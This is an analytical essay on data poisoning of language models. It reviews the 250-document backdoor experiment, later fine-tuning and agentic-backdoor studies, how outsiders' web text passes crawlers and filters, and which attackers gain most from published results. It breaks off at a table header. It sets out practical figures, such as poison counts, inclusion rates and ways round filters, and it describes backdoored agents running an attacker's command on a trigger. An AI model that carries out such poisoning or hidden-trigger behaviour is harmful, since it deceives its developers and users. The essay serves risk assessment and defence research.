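# Which kinds of poisoner gain most from published poisoning results

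## What poisoning is, and how to measure what a publication gives an attacker

Data poisoning means planting text in a language model's training data so that the model learns something the planter wants. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from more text than any staff could read, and much of it comes from web pages, which anyone can write. For several years researchers have tested how little planted text is enough and published the results, largely to warn developers, but would-be poisoners can read them too. How much a poisoner gains from a paper depends on how training works, which parts of it the poisoner can reach, and what the poisoner could have done without the paper.

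### How a model is made, and where text gets in

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey written for policymakers by a team that included over 100 independent experts, divides the making of a model into stages. Developers first gather text from across the internet and clean it by removing duplicates, filtering out harmful material and evening out the mix of topics. They then begin pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which the model repeatedly guesses the next piece of a text. After each wrong guess, an algorithm slightly adjusts the strengths of the connections inside the model (the "weights"). Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and it produces a base model, which can continue almost any text but does not yet behave like an assistant.

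Post-training teaches the model how to behave. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the base model further on examples they have chosen, such as questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, they reward the outputs they want and penalise those they do not, often using ratings from human reviewers. Most of this material never appears on the public web. In *AI Integrity*, a policy report on secret tampering with AI systems, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) therefore conclude that an attacker can poison pretraining data from outside the company but generally has to be inside it to poison post-training data. However, some post-training data comes from users' ratings of the answers they get, and some comes from outside contractors. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) point out in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that adversaries could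 infiltrate these contractors, but add that the feasibility of this route is less well studied.

A chatbot also takes in text that played no part in its training. ChatGPT, for example, combines several models with other software, including tools for accessing the web. When someone asks such a system about last night's election, the software runs a search and gives the model passages from the pages it finds, along with the question. The model uses both to write its answer, and its weights don't change.

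### Backdoors, untriggered changes and planted search results

Suppose a seller of vitamins fills a few hundred web pages with the claim that its pills cure insomnia, a developer's crawler collects the pages, and the next model repeats the claim. That would be a simple case of data poisoning. What a model learns from poisoned data can take two forms, one easier to notice than the other.

A backdoor is a behaviour that a model learns to show only when the input contains a certain cue, called the trigger. *Gaperon* (2025) describes a family of English-French models whose developers put harmless backdoors into the pretraining data for other researchers to study. A sequence of three Latin words makes the models switch from English to French, and a different sequence makes them switch to German. Backdoors worry people in security because a tester who does not know the trigger sees an ordinary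 model.

An untriggered change is a learned shift in what the model says to everyone, such as a false belief or a preference for a brand. *Layer of Truth* (2025) continued the pretraining of existing models on false statements of fact. The false beliefs carried over to tasks and languages that the poisoned text had not covered, and some models produced coherent justifications for them, such as helium having four protons (it has two). Banerjee and Aarne regard systematic ideological bias as the least concerning form of subversion, because an evaluator can expose it by asking about politics often enough. That is fair for a strong political slant, but less reassuring for a mild preference for one make of car, which evaluators may not think to look for.

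Retrieval manipulation uses the other route into a chatbot, its live search. Someone plants web pages for the search to find, which changes the chatbot's answers without changing the model. *FORGE* (2026) used planted documents to mislead "deep research agents", programs that search, read and write up a report over many steps. The researchers ran all the experiments offline on local copies of three such agents and did not release the planted documents. Retrieval manipulation is easy to confuse with poisoning because the same page can be used for both, but the timing differs. A poisoned page has no effect until a model is trained on it, and may then affect that model for as long as people use it. A page planted for search works once the search finds it and stops working once the page is gone.

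### Who would do it

Insiders have authorised or stolen access to a developer's private data, code or training systems. Banerjee and Aarne list ideology, foreign recruitment and personal grievance among insiders' motives. They single out executives, who might want a model with a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve the interests of a particular person or organisation. Insiders can reach post-training data and study the filters their text has to pass. The main restraint on them is the prospect of prosecution. Everyone else is an outsider, who can only publish or edit content that a developer may later collect.

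State influence operations want large numbers of people to believe a government's version of events. They have money, staff and patience, and they can run many websites at once. Unlike most other outsiders, a state can also gain an insider's reach by recruiting a developer's employee or hacking in. Banerjee and Aarne judge states the most likely attackers, though the diplomatic consequences of getting caught hold them back. That judgment mainly concerns sabotage and espionage, however, and planting a backdoor in military software is a different job from spreading propaganda.

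Commercial manipulators want chatbots to mention or recommend a client. Banerjee and Aarne leave financially motivated groups off their list of top threats, arguing that ransomware and data theft pay better and are technically easier. That reasoning applies to criminal gangs but not to advertising agencies, which compare the price of planted pages with the price of advertisements. An agency also has no use for a backdoor, since it wants every customer to hear the recommendation.

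Lone actors and small groups have the most varied motives, such as protest, curiosity, extremist politics and a wish to remove a model's safeguards. They work from the public web and are usually short of money, skill or both. Banerjee and Aarne write that tight budgets and modest skills push terrorist organisations toward crude poisoning of public datasets, with a lower chance of success than a state would have.

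### Uplift

Uplift is what an attacker can do, or will try, only because of a publication. The definition follows the debate over open models, whose weights anyone can download. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) judges the danger of releasing such a model by its "marginal risk", the risk it adds to what existed before. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) draws the implication that a model adds little if it merely reproduces capabilities already available cheaply elsewhere. The 2024 paper also reviewed earlier studies of misuse and found some of their assessments incomplete. Those studies may have been right about what they measured, but they were not enough on their own to show that open models had increased the risk. Similarly, a poisoning experiment can establish what planted text does to a model without showing what its readers could already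 do before it was published.

A publication can help an attacker in three ways, which are worth keeping apart because different people need them.

- It can encourage an attempt. Someone who had the means all along, but took poisoning for a fantasy, now thinks it might work.
- It can save effort. An attacker who knows roughly how much text is enough need not overproduce or spend months on trials.
- It can teach a method, something the attacker would not have thought of or could not have made to work.

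Publishing a poisoning result does not change how models learn. Souly and colleagues found that about 250 documents could implant a simple backdoor in models of every size they tested, and this was already true before they published. An attacker who had planted ten thousand suitable documents without knowing the result would presumably have succeeded too. The finding's uplift therefore consists entirely of what people do differently once they know roughly how many documents the attack needs.

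### Three links in a chain

A poisoning attempt has to get through three steps, and one can write its chance of success as a product:

success = (enough text gets in) × (the model learns the effect) × (the effect survives later training and checks)

Each factor is the probability that a step succeeds, given that the earlier steps did. The first is the inclusion rate, the share of an outsider's published pages that end up in a model's training data. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) divide it into the chances that an outsider can add text to a page, that the text is still there after a crawler has extracted the page, and that it passes the developer's filters. For the one route they studied in detail, the product was about 0.13%, so the inclusion rate can be very low. For an experimenter who mixes the poison into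 the data directly, the first factor is always 1.

An example with invented numbers shows why the least likely step matters most. An outsider has a 2% chance of getting enough text in, a 50% chance that the model learns the effect and a 30% chance that the effect survives, so the overall chance of success is 0.3%. If a publication teaches this outsider to write text that a model is certain to learn from, the second chance doubles to 100% and overall success rises to 0.6%. A publication that instead raised the first chance from 2% to 20% would bring overall success to 3%. An insider who can edit the data directly has a first chance close to 100%, so learning to write such text raises the insider's overall success from about 15% to about 30%. That is a gain of about 15 percentage points, compared with 0.3 for the outsider, although both have doubled their chances.

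So a finding helps an actor most when it raises the factor that was limiting them, and very little if another factor is still close to zero. Encouragement leaves all three factors unchanged but raises the number of people who try. If the product of the factors is tiny, many new attempts may produce no successes, but they can still leave developers with a lot of cleanup.

### Shevlane and Dafoe's framework

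In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) asked when publishing research helps people who would misuse it more than people who would prevent the misuse. They wrote after a dispute over GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI had declined to release in full in 2019. Both OpenAI and its critics borrowed arguments from computer security, where publishing a flaw often helps the defence because a patch is usually quick to write, closes the hole completely, and reaches users over the internet. Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that AI research in general has these properties. Their tentative view was that publication would be a net loss for security in a significant fraction of cases. They considered only effects on security, not the wider benefits of open science.

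On the defenders' side they list five factors. One is whether defenders would have had the knowledge anyway. Large AI developers employ many of the people most likely to discover a poisoning risk, so a published warning is worth less to them than to a small developer or a government buyer. Another is whether defenders can understand and apply what they read, as a developer with its own data team can. A third is how many more people will work on a solution after the warning. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that many will, arguing that the field still rewards attack papers more than defence papers even where the main threats are well mapped.

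The two remaining factors are whether an effective solution exists and how easy it is to spread. Poisoning is hard to solve because developers train on text that no one has read in full, and testers have little chance of finding a backdoor. Spreading a solution looks easier. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast software with master-key locks, which someone would have to replace building by building. Poisoning is closer to software, because a developer that improves its filter protects every later model it trains. Models already in use are harder to fix. Graf and colleagues note that poisoned pretraining data may require retraining from scratch, and nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it.

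The attackers' side has two main factors. The first is counterfactual possession, which means whether an attacker would get the knowledge without the publication. An attacker might discover it independently. A state with its own machine-learning staff could run modest poisoning experiments, but the largest ones are beyond most attackers. Anthropic, which develops Claude and was a partner in the work of Souly and colleagues, says that earlier research tended to be small because pretraining takes so much computing power. Attackers might also learn from one another. For example, a trick found by one marketing agency can spread when its staff or clients move to other agencies.

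Another research group might also publish the same thing next month. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should ignore this possibility and ask "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" Their advice conflicts with a strict reading of uplift, which counts each paper only for what it adds to earlier papers. On that reading, every paper can look harmless even when the literature as a whole is not. Souly and colleagues use this reasoning to defend their work when they note that the attacks they performed already existed in the literature. To find out which kinds of poisoner gain from published results, it is better to compare against a world in which the whole line of research had stayed private. The strict reading is still useful for judging what a single paper changed.

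The second factor is absorption and application capacity, which Shevlane and Dafoe divide into three parts. Receptiveness is whether attackers will read and understand the research. People who would never open a technical paper will still hear about a single memorable number. Sufficiency is how much of what an attacker needs the publication contains. Poisoning papers score low on this, because an outsider with a complete recipe for the text would still have to get it into someone else's training data. Transferability is whether knowledge meant for defence also helps attackers. Graf and colleagues raise this worry about developers who publish their data sources and filtering tools in full, and say that how far an adversary could exploit them remains to be analysed.

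Shevlane and Dafoe use these two factors to derive a "Goldilocks zone" of people who gain most from publication because they are capable enough to use a result but could not have found it themselves. The zone's position depends on what researchers release. Ready-made code helps less skilled attackers most, while a scientific insight alone is most useful to strong teams that had narrowly missed it. Shevlane and Dafoe also warn against considering only the most capable actor, because many weaker actors might need help even if a state does not.

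Their diagram has a single axis, capability, but poisoning needs a second one for access. A junior engineer with permission to edit post-training data may need only ordinary skill to use a published result, while a far more skilled outsider can understand the same paper perfectly and still be unable to get enough text into the training data.

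## The 250-document experiment and its authors' case for publishing

In October 2025, Souly and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI, a government body that tests AI systems) and the Alan Turing Institute published what they describe as the largest pretraining poisoning experiments to date. They tested how many poisoned documents it takes to give a model a backdoor, and whether that number grows with the model's size. Because they were training the models themselves, they could mix the poisoned documents straight into the training data without having to get them past anyone.

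### Seventy-two models

Until then, researchers had usually stated the size of a pretraining attack as a share of the training data. A common figure was 0.1%, which Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) used in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. Developers train bigger models on more text, so if an attacker needs a fixed share of the data, bigger models should be harder to poison because they require more poisoned documents.

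Souly and colleagues trained models from scratch at four sizes: 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights). They used about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, which came to 12 billion tokens for the smallest model and 260 billion for the largest. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each dataset. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text, to vary the amount of data while keeping model size fixed. They trained each of the 24 resulting combinations three times with different random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

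The poison trained the models to produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared in the prompt and to write normally otherwise. The researchers chose gibberish partly because they could detect it in a base model, before any post-training. They measured it by perplexity, which is high when each next token is hard to predict, as in random text. They compared the perplexity of a model's output with and without the trigger, and treated a rise of more than 50 as noticeable breakdown.

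The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents and succeeded at every size with 250, where the final increase in perplexity was above 200. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's, so the attack still worked on the largest model with a poisoned share about 22 times smaller.

The strength of the response varied between models. In Anthropic's charts for the 250-document runs, the smallest model finished with a rise of about 240, and the others mostly between 400 and 500. The backdoor also tended to appear slightly sooner in the larger models, after roughly 100 to 125 poisoned documents. These differences are small, but they count against the idea that larger models are harder to poison.

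Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025) had earlier found similar evidence in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*. They fine-tuned 24 open models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on data that was between 0.5% and 2% harmful. The larger models generally learned the harmful behaviour faster, although Google's Gemma-2 models probably showed the opposite trend. After five passes through the data, the general trend was also not statistically significant for the one backdoor they tested. Unlike Souly and colleagues, who varied the number and share of poisoned examples separately, they gave every model 5,000 examples, so 0.5% always meant 25 harmful ones and the effects of number and share could not be separated.

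Souly and colleagues point out that larger models can learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution. This could explain why the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data. It cannot be the whole explanation, because the 600-million and 2-billion-parameter models also needed similar numbers of poisoned documents when only the amount of clean text changed. Another plausible reason is that clean text almost never contains the trigger, so training on it does little to make the model unlearn what the trigger means.

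If that second reason is right, the result may not carry over to changes that need no trigger. A planted claim that a certain car is unreliable competes with other writing about the car, and a bigger dataset contains more of that writing. The experiment didn't use any of its 72 models to test planting a belief or a preference, which is what propagandists and advertisers would want to do.

### Fine-tuning

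Souly and colleagues then repeated the test in fine-tuning, where developers usually choose the data. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless trigger words followed the request. When they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 samples, the backdoor's success still depended on the number of poisoned samples.

They found the same with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they trained through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to switch from English to German. The switch worked more than 80% of the time once the data held between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the whole dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. Ninety examples are 9% of the smaller dataset and 0.09% of the larger. Under a formula the researchers fitted to these runs, an attacker would need roughly five extra examples for a hundredfold increase in data, though they warn that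 many other formulas would fit the same range.

Other factors changed the number of poisoned examples needed much more. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights, and when the researchers cut it sixteenfold, the number needed for the German switch rose from 20 to 90. In the Llama runs, the backdoor nearly vanished when all the poison came first and enough clean data followed. An insider at the developer may know the learning rate and the data order, which an outsider has to guess.

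The fine-tuning result is more useful than the pretraining result to an insider, or to someone who has infiltrated a data contractor. Such a person can already place examples and mainly worries that a colleague will notice them. Ninety poisoned examples among 100,000 are much easier to hide than 9,000. But as Souly and colleagues note, Wan and colleagues had already shown in 2023 that 100 poisoned examples in fine-tuning data could make a model treat arbitrary phrases as negative. An insider with access to the training systems could also have run the test privately. The new finding was that a larger clean dataset would hardly raise the number of poisoned examples needed.

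### How large was the saving?

Anthropic described creating 250 documents as "trivial compared to creating millions". Whether an attacker would otherwise have created millions depends on how many they thought they needed before the result was published.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them come to 420,000 tokens. An attacker who believed that 0.1% of the training data had to be poisoned would have expected to plant 260 million tokens for the 13-billion-parameter model, or about 155,000 documents of the same length. That is about 620 times as many as 250. But Zhang and colleagues had also reported that a gibberish backdoor worked at 0.001% and survived post-training. At that share, the same model would take about 1,550 documents, or about 6 times as many as 250.

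| Training data | Documents needed if the share is 0.1% | Documents needed if the share is 0.001% | What Souly and colleagues found sufficient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 billion tokens (their smallest model) | about 7,100 | about 70 | 250 |
| 260 billion tokens (their largest model) | about 155,000 | about 1,550 | 250 |
| 10 trillion tokens (hypothetical) | about 6 million | about 60,000 | not tested |

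An attacker who trusted the 0.001% rule would have planted about 70 documents against the smallest model and presumably failed, since even 100 were too few. For a dataset of 10 trillion tokens, the apparent reduction in documents needed is either 240-fold or 24,000-fold, but this assumes that 250 documents would still suffice, which nobody has shown.

A third baseline is the absolute amount of poison in the 2024 paper by Zhang and colleagues. They trained all their models on the same 100 billion tokens, so 0.001% was always one million tokens. The next smaller share they tried, equal to 100,000 tokens, did not clearly work. The later experiment's threshold fell within that range, between 168,000 tokens (the 100 documents that failed) and 420,000. Part of the agreement may be luck, because the two teams wrote their poison differently and measured it at different stages. Still, someone who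 had read the 2024 paper closely and thought in amounts rather than shares already had about the right order of magnitude. That reader had no reason, though, to think the amount would stay the same as datasets grew.

So the size of the uplift depends on what the poisoner already believed. A state programme with its own machine-learning staff would probably know the earlier paper, and the 2025 paper would have cut the number of poisoned documents it needed perhaps two- to sixfold on a model of the tested size. A small group that had only heard that chatbots learn from trillions of words might have dismissed the idea. The 2025 paper could make a project that had seemed impossible to them sound like a weekend's work, even though it gave them no new way into anyone's dataset. Either poisoner would probably save only a modest amount of money, since language models can write text in bulk cheaply.

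### What the experiment left open, and what came after

Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour that does little harm. Anthropic said it was unclear whether the pattern would hold for larger models or for more harmful behaviours, such as writing insecure code, which earlier work had found harder to implant. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) similarly interprets the result as making poisoning of the data pipeline more plausible, but not as proof that 250 documents could teach a frontier model a complex scheme for stealing data.

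Later fine-tuning experiments suggest that the number of poisoned examples needed depends on the behaviour. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, with a backdoor that made it secretly call outside software. As before, success depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. But no run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed the backdoor, even where 750 made up 49% of the data, and success became common only from about 1,000. That is roughly ten times what the German switch needed in GPT-3.5 Turbo. The number is "near-constant" as the dataset grows, but it can differ between behaviours, so someone who plans on 250 documents for a different behaviour may be badly wrong.

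Adding clean data can also make poisoning more effective. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models on poisoned examples tied to the user name Michael to get them to answer in German. A small Gemma model gave no German answers after training on the poison alone, but answered in German 98.7% of the time with the largest amount of clean data added. With the dataset size fixed, success peaked at 58.7% with 30% poison and fell to zero when all the data was poisoned. A developer who tests suspicious examples without clean data could therefore wrongly conclude that they are harmless.

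The largest gap was whether a pretraining backdoor would survive the training that produces a real chatbot. Souly and colleagues partly tested this in Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, using a backdoor that made it switch languages. Further pretraining on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor. A short stage of simulated alignment cut it almost to zero, but that stage trained the model to answer German questions in English, which directly opposes the backdoor's effect. A developer who doesn't know what a backdoor does cannot design such training. Souly and colleagues acknowledged that they had not assessed whether backdoors persist through realistic post-training.

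*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) came much closer to a realistic test. Two of its authors, Nicholas Carlini and Javier Rando, had also worked on the 250-document paper. The team pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1% were poison. They then used clean data to train the models as agents, which carry out tasks by running commands on a user's computer. The backdoor made an agent run an attacker's command when the trigger appeared.

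The backdoor survived all of the post-training, including a final stage of reinforcement learning. The researchers gave each agent 32 tries at each test prompt and counted the attack as successful if any try produced the command. By that measure, it succeeded on 92.7% of prompts for the largest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 13.1% for the smallest. With a rarer kind of trigger, it succeeded on only 10.5% of prompts for the largest model. The attack still had some success on the largest model at a poison share of 0.0005%, which is 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 in the earlier experiment.

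The gibberish result is much less reassuring after this study, which produced dangerous behaviour that lasted. The study does not extend the finding about document counts, because models of all three sizes were trained on the same amount of text. It also counts one success in 32 tries as a successful attack, which favours the attacker, and each test with less poison was run only once. As of October 2026, no one appears to have publicly tested the count on a model above 13 billion parameters, so applying the figure of 250 to the largest commercial models is still an extrapolation. The results from smaller models, though, give little reason to expect that size alone would protect them.

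### The case for publishing

In their ethics statement, Souly and colleagues concede that releasing the work "could make malicious actors more likely to attempt data-poisoning attacks". They thought the benefits outweighed this risk and gave several reasons. Anthropic gave others in its public post.

They released no code or data. Withholding them probably did little to hinder attackers, because gibberish takes no skill to write and Zhang and colleagues had announced in 2024 that they would release scripts for all four of their attacks, including one with the same purpose. Hu and colleagues have since made their code public.

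Souly and colleagues also pointed out that they had not demonstrated an attack from start to finish, because none of their attacks had survived realistic post-training. This was accurate but weak reassurance even then, because Zhang and colleagues had already reported a gibberish backdoor that lasted through post-training. Souly and colleagues noted that result themselves when they called the evidence inconclusive. A year later, Hu and colleagues showed that a backdoor for a much more harmful behaviour could also last through post-training.

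Their main argument for publishing is that defenders move second. An attacker must commit to the poisoned text, and the developer can then inspect the dataset and the finished model, so drawing attention to the danger should help developers more than attackers. UK AISI similarly said it hoped to spur others to protect their models.

In a single training run, the attacker does have to act before the developer inspects the data and the model, but this helps the developer only if they can find the poison. If poison has to make up 0.1% of the data, about one document in 1,000 is bad. If 250 documents are enough to poison the 13-billion-parameter model, and all documents are about the same length, the figure is one in 620,000. Inspecting the finished model may not help much either. Hu and colleagues found that their poisoned agents almost never ran the attacker's command without the trigger and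 scored about as well as clean ones on ordinary tests. An outside attacker can also try again, because pages left online may enter the next crawl and their owner can rewrite them in the meantime.

The warning still had some value. Developers who believed that only large numbers of bad documents could do harm would have looked for those, and now have a reason to look for small clusters. The warning helped developers outside the collaboration most, because Anthropic knew the result before anyone else.

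But the authors had conceded that publishing could encourage poisoners, and some of that encouragement came from how people retold the result. Anthropic's post stated the limits clearly. UK AISI's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* states that backdoors can make models leak sensitive data but omits that the backdoor in this study produced gibberish. On an Oxford website, Xander Davies and Yarin Gal, two of the paper's authors, announced that 250 documents can create a backdoor "regardless of model size or training data volume", although the team had tested nothing above 13 billion parameters. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of AI security threats, repeats the number and the range of model sizes in its summary of the finding but also leaves out the gibberish. A person deciding whether to try poisoning is more likely to read one of these short versions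 than the paper's appendices.

### Was access the real obstacle?

Anthropic's most specific argument was that the result is "somewhat less useful for attackers". In its view, the main obstacle for attackers had been getting any of their text into a training set, much more than the exact number of examples they could insert. It added that anyone who could guarantee the inclusion of one poisoned web page could always make the page bigger.

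This is in tension with the paper, in which Souly and colleagues write that attacks do not become harder as models scale up and "instead, they become easier". They reason that a larger dataset offers more places to plant text while the number of documents needed stays nearly the same. But that makes attacks easier only if the number of documents needed was part of what made them difficult.

The relation between the two is simple arithmetic for an outsider who spreads text over many sites:

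pages to publish = documents needed ÷ inclusion rate

Halving the number of documents needed helps this attacker exactly as much as doubling the inclusion rate. Graf and colleagues estimate that an attacker using public comments would have to try 100,000 to a million pages to get 250 documents included. An attacker who believed 155,000 documents were needed would have expected to try about 620 times as many pages, and would very likely have given up.

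Anthropic's argument is strongest for attackers who have either ample access to the training data or none. Needing fewer documents changes little for someone whose pages no developer collects, or for an insider who can edit the data, though it makes the insider harder to catch. The argument is weakest for attackers who can get more than 250 documents into a dataset but fewer than they thought they needed. For the 13-billion-parameter model, that range is 250 to 155,000 documents with the 0.1% baseline, and a well-funded network of websites might fall inside it. With the 0.001% baseline, the range is only 250 to about 1,550. Anthropic's two claims about the number cannot both be right for an attacker in this range. It used the larger contrast, 250 documents against millions, to explain why the finding was important, but treated the number as secondary when it explained why publishing was safe.

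The paper's claim that growing datasets give outsiders more openings holds only if the developer gathers the added text from places where outsiders can write. A developer who adds licensed books, or text generated by its own models, enlarges the dataset without creating more of these openings.

Another of the paper's findings complicates the remark about the bigger page. During training, a model processes a batch of text pieces and then adjusts its weights once, which is called a gradient step. In the Pythia experiments, when Souly and colleagues packed more poison into each batch, the model needed more poison in total. They suspect that it has to take a certain number of gradient steps on poisoned data before it learns the behaviour. In a related test, they filled entire batches with 1,024 pieces of poison each, and the backdoor still needed about four batches to become strong.

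Suppose an attacker put all 420,000 tokens on a single page, about the length of several novels. Pythia is trained on pieces of 2,048 tokens, so the page would make about 205 pieces. If the developer's software shuffles those pieces thoroughly across the training data, they will be spread over many batches and behave much like separate documents, as Anthropic assumes in its remark. If the software keeps them together, all 205 could fall into one batch of 1,024 and yield a single gradient step, which on this evidence would probably not be enough. The developer might also cut the page short or discard it. Souly and colleagues noticed the effect only where batches held a lot of poison, at least 10% in their main tests, and they doubted that a realistic attack would reach such densities. A single enormous page might reach about 20% if its pieces stayed together.

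A sounder version of the remark is that the owner of a website that a developer reliably collects can add more pages to it. Separate pages are more likely to end up in separate batches, which mostly answers the objection about gradient steps. The number of documents was never much of an obstacle for such an owner, so Anthropic's argument holds in that case. It does not hold for someone who leaves comments on strangers' websites and cannot tell which comments, if any, a developer will keep.

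## What outsiders can place in training data, and what lasts

Unlike Souly and colleagues, an outsider has to get text collected by a developer's crawler and past its filters, and post-training may then remove what the model learned from it.

### Image lists and encyclopedia copies

By 2023, hundreds of papers had examined what an attacker could achieve by changing a training dataset. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues asked whether an outsider could change one in practice, and found two weaknesses.

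Outsiders could place pictures in some image datasets by buying web addresses the datasets listed. Dataset makers often share a list of web addresses with captions, because sharing the pictures themselves would take too much storage or raise copyright and privacy problems. Everyone who uses the list has to download the pictures, and by then some of the addresses have new owners, who can put up different pictures. Carlini and colleagues estimated that about $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million captioned images. In an offline test, replacing 1,000 images was enough to make an image model mislabel a chosen picture 60% of the time.

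The other weakness was in Wikipedia. Volunteers usually undo vandalism quickly, but developers train language models on periodic copies of the encyclopedia, and a bad edit that gets into a copy stays there after volunteers have corrected the live page. The team estimated that an attacker could have altered 6.5% of the English articles in a copy. They thought a real attacker would probably fall short of this, because Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and bans abusers.

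Zhang and colleagues later converted the Wikipedia estimate into a share of a language model's training data. They took Wikipedia to be 4.3% of Dolma, an open pretraining dataset, and concluded that an attacker could poison up to 0.27% of it, nearly three times the 0.1% they used in their experiments. But the 4.3% looks too high. Graf and colleagues put Wikipedia at 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a later version. Share of documents and share of text are different measures, and the two versions differ in content, but Wikipedia articles would have to be about 64 times as long as the average document to close the gap. At 0.067%, an attacker could tamper with only about 0.004% of the dataset. The lower figure matters a great deal to an attacker who needs a fixed share of the data, but hardly at all to one who needs a few hundred documents, because 6.5% of English Wikipedia is hundreds of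 thousands of articles.

Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers of all ten datasets they had studied. They also warned researchers at Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, who acknowledged the problem. Six of the datasets now come with cryptographic hashes, digital fingerprints that let software reject any picture that has changed. The team also added a hash check to the most popular download tool. However, the check also rejects pictures with harmless changes, such as resizing. In one older dataset, 2.9 million of the original pictures were still online, but only 1.1 million still matched their hashes. Three datasets released after the first version of the paper had no hashes.

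The team also looked for signs that someone had already exploited the image weakness, and found none. So attackers probably learned something new from the paper, but the maintainers also got a way to fix the weakness. No similar fix exists for ordinary web pages, which supply most of a language model's pretraining text, because according to the paper, nobody has a trusted original of the web to compare a page with.

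### How much outside text gets through

Developers throw away most of what they crawl. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on an open language model, describes starting with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Rule-based filtering and the removal of duplicates left 9.7 billion, or 3.8%. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that removing exact copies cut a pool of 245 billion pages to 97 billion, before any other filtering.

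A new, original page probably has a better than 3.8% chance of being kept, since many of the discarded documents were copies. The odds also depend on which filters the developer uses. Beam's developers calculated that a commonly used set would have removed 80% to 88% of the text on science, coding and mathematics pages, so they chose their own. A page that one company discards may end up in another company's model, and an outsider usually cannot find out which companies kept it.

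Graf and colleagues came closer to measuring an outsider's odds by studying public comments. They found comment sections on 3.4% of the pages they sampled. Of the comments they inserted into saved copies of such pages, 71.9% were still in the text after extraction, and 5.5% of those got through the filters. Multiplying the three gives the 0.13% inclusion rate. The first factor is the smallest, but it only reflects how few web pages have comments. For pages with comments, the other two factors give an inclusion rate of about 4%. That estimate does not account for moderators and spam filters, which the team could not test because it posted nothing on live websites.

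There was little sign that the filters detected the poison. They kept 5.5% of pages with planted comments and 7.2% of pages with ordinary ones, which was not a significant difference. The same method showed that advertisements, which also put an outsider's words on other people's pages, don't work for planting poison, because a typical crawler doesn't save their text.

Graf and colleagues combine these odds with the 250-document result, which is a problem because their comments are much shorter than those documents. The comments averaged 37.5 words, so 250 of them come to about 9,400 words, or perhaps 12,500 tokens. The 250 documents in the earlier experiment held 420,000 tokens, more than 30 times as much. Nobody has shown that 250 short comments, each surrounded by a page of someone else's writing, would implant anything.

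*Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tracked the output of three tools that activists use against AI crawlers. Two are "tarpits", which trap a crawler in an endless maze of generated pages. The third, Poison Fountain, serves text and code with deliberate mistakes. The paper reports 564 distinct documents from such tools in Common Crawl, and one tarpit page in FineWeb, a public pretraining dataset built from Common Crawl. Many of the pages probably entered Common Crawl too late for FineWeb, so these counts don't give an inclusion rate. They do show that junk from a hobbyist's server can get into a filtered dataset.

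Zhang, Jiang and colleagues also ran the tools' output through copies of developers' filters. A code pipeline kept 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code, against 95.0% of real code from GitHub, although two-thirds of the Poison Fountain samples the researchers checked by hand were faulty. This tested only the filters, because the pipeline takes its code from public repositories and somebody would first have to upload the faulty code there. The text filters passed only 16.4% of one tarpit's output, but a trivial formatting change raised this to 91.9%. The filters tested whether a document looked normal and could not check whether it was true.

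This helps propagandists and advertisers, who write fluent prose anyway, more than it helps someone planting gibberish. Some developers now have a language model rewrite web pages before training on them, which increases that advantage. When Graf and colleagues tested such rewriting on several kinds of poison, it removed gibberish but kept about two-thirds of the planted claims about brands and facts.

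Governments that own news outlets have little trouble getting text into training data. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) counted 118 million state-media articles that had passed the filters in FineWeb and its multilingual companion. State media made up 0.19% of the English pages in 2025. Outlets under government editorial control supplied 93% of these state-media pages, up from 39% in 2013. Much of the recent rise came from independent outlets blocking crawlers. State media's share is far higher in languages with little text online. They supply 17.8% of the Uyghur pages, and more than half of those come from controlled outlets.

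The English figure is higher than the 0.1% of poison in many experiments, but the comparison overstates the propagandists' influence. The pages come from many rival governments, including the US government, and cover subjects as varied as football and floods, so the share devoted to any single claim must be tiny. Developers can also filter by source and subject. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose developers screen out Russian state propaganda, citing a network of more than 190 pro-Russian websites that a French agency exposed in 2024.

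### What survives post-training

The 2024 experiments by Zhang and colleagues are still among the few to compare several poisoning goals under the same conditions. The team trained models of 600 million to 7 billion parameters, each on data that was 0.1% poisoned, then turned them into chatbots using clean data.

| Goal | Trigger? | After post-training |
| --- | --- | --- |
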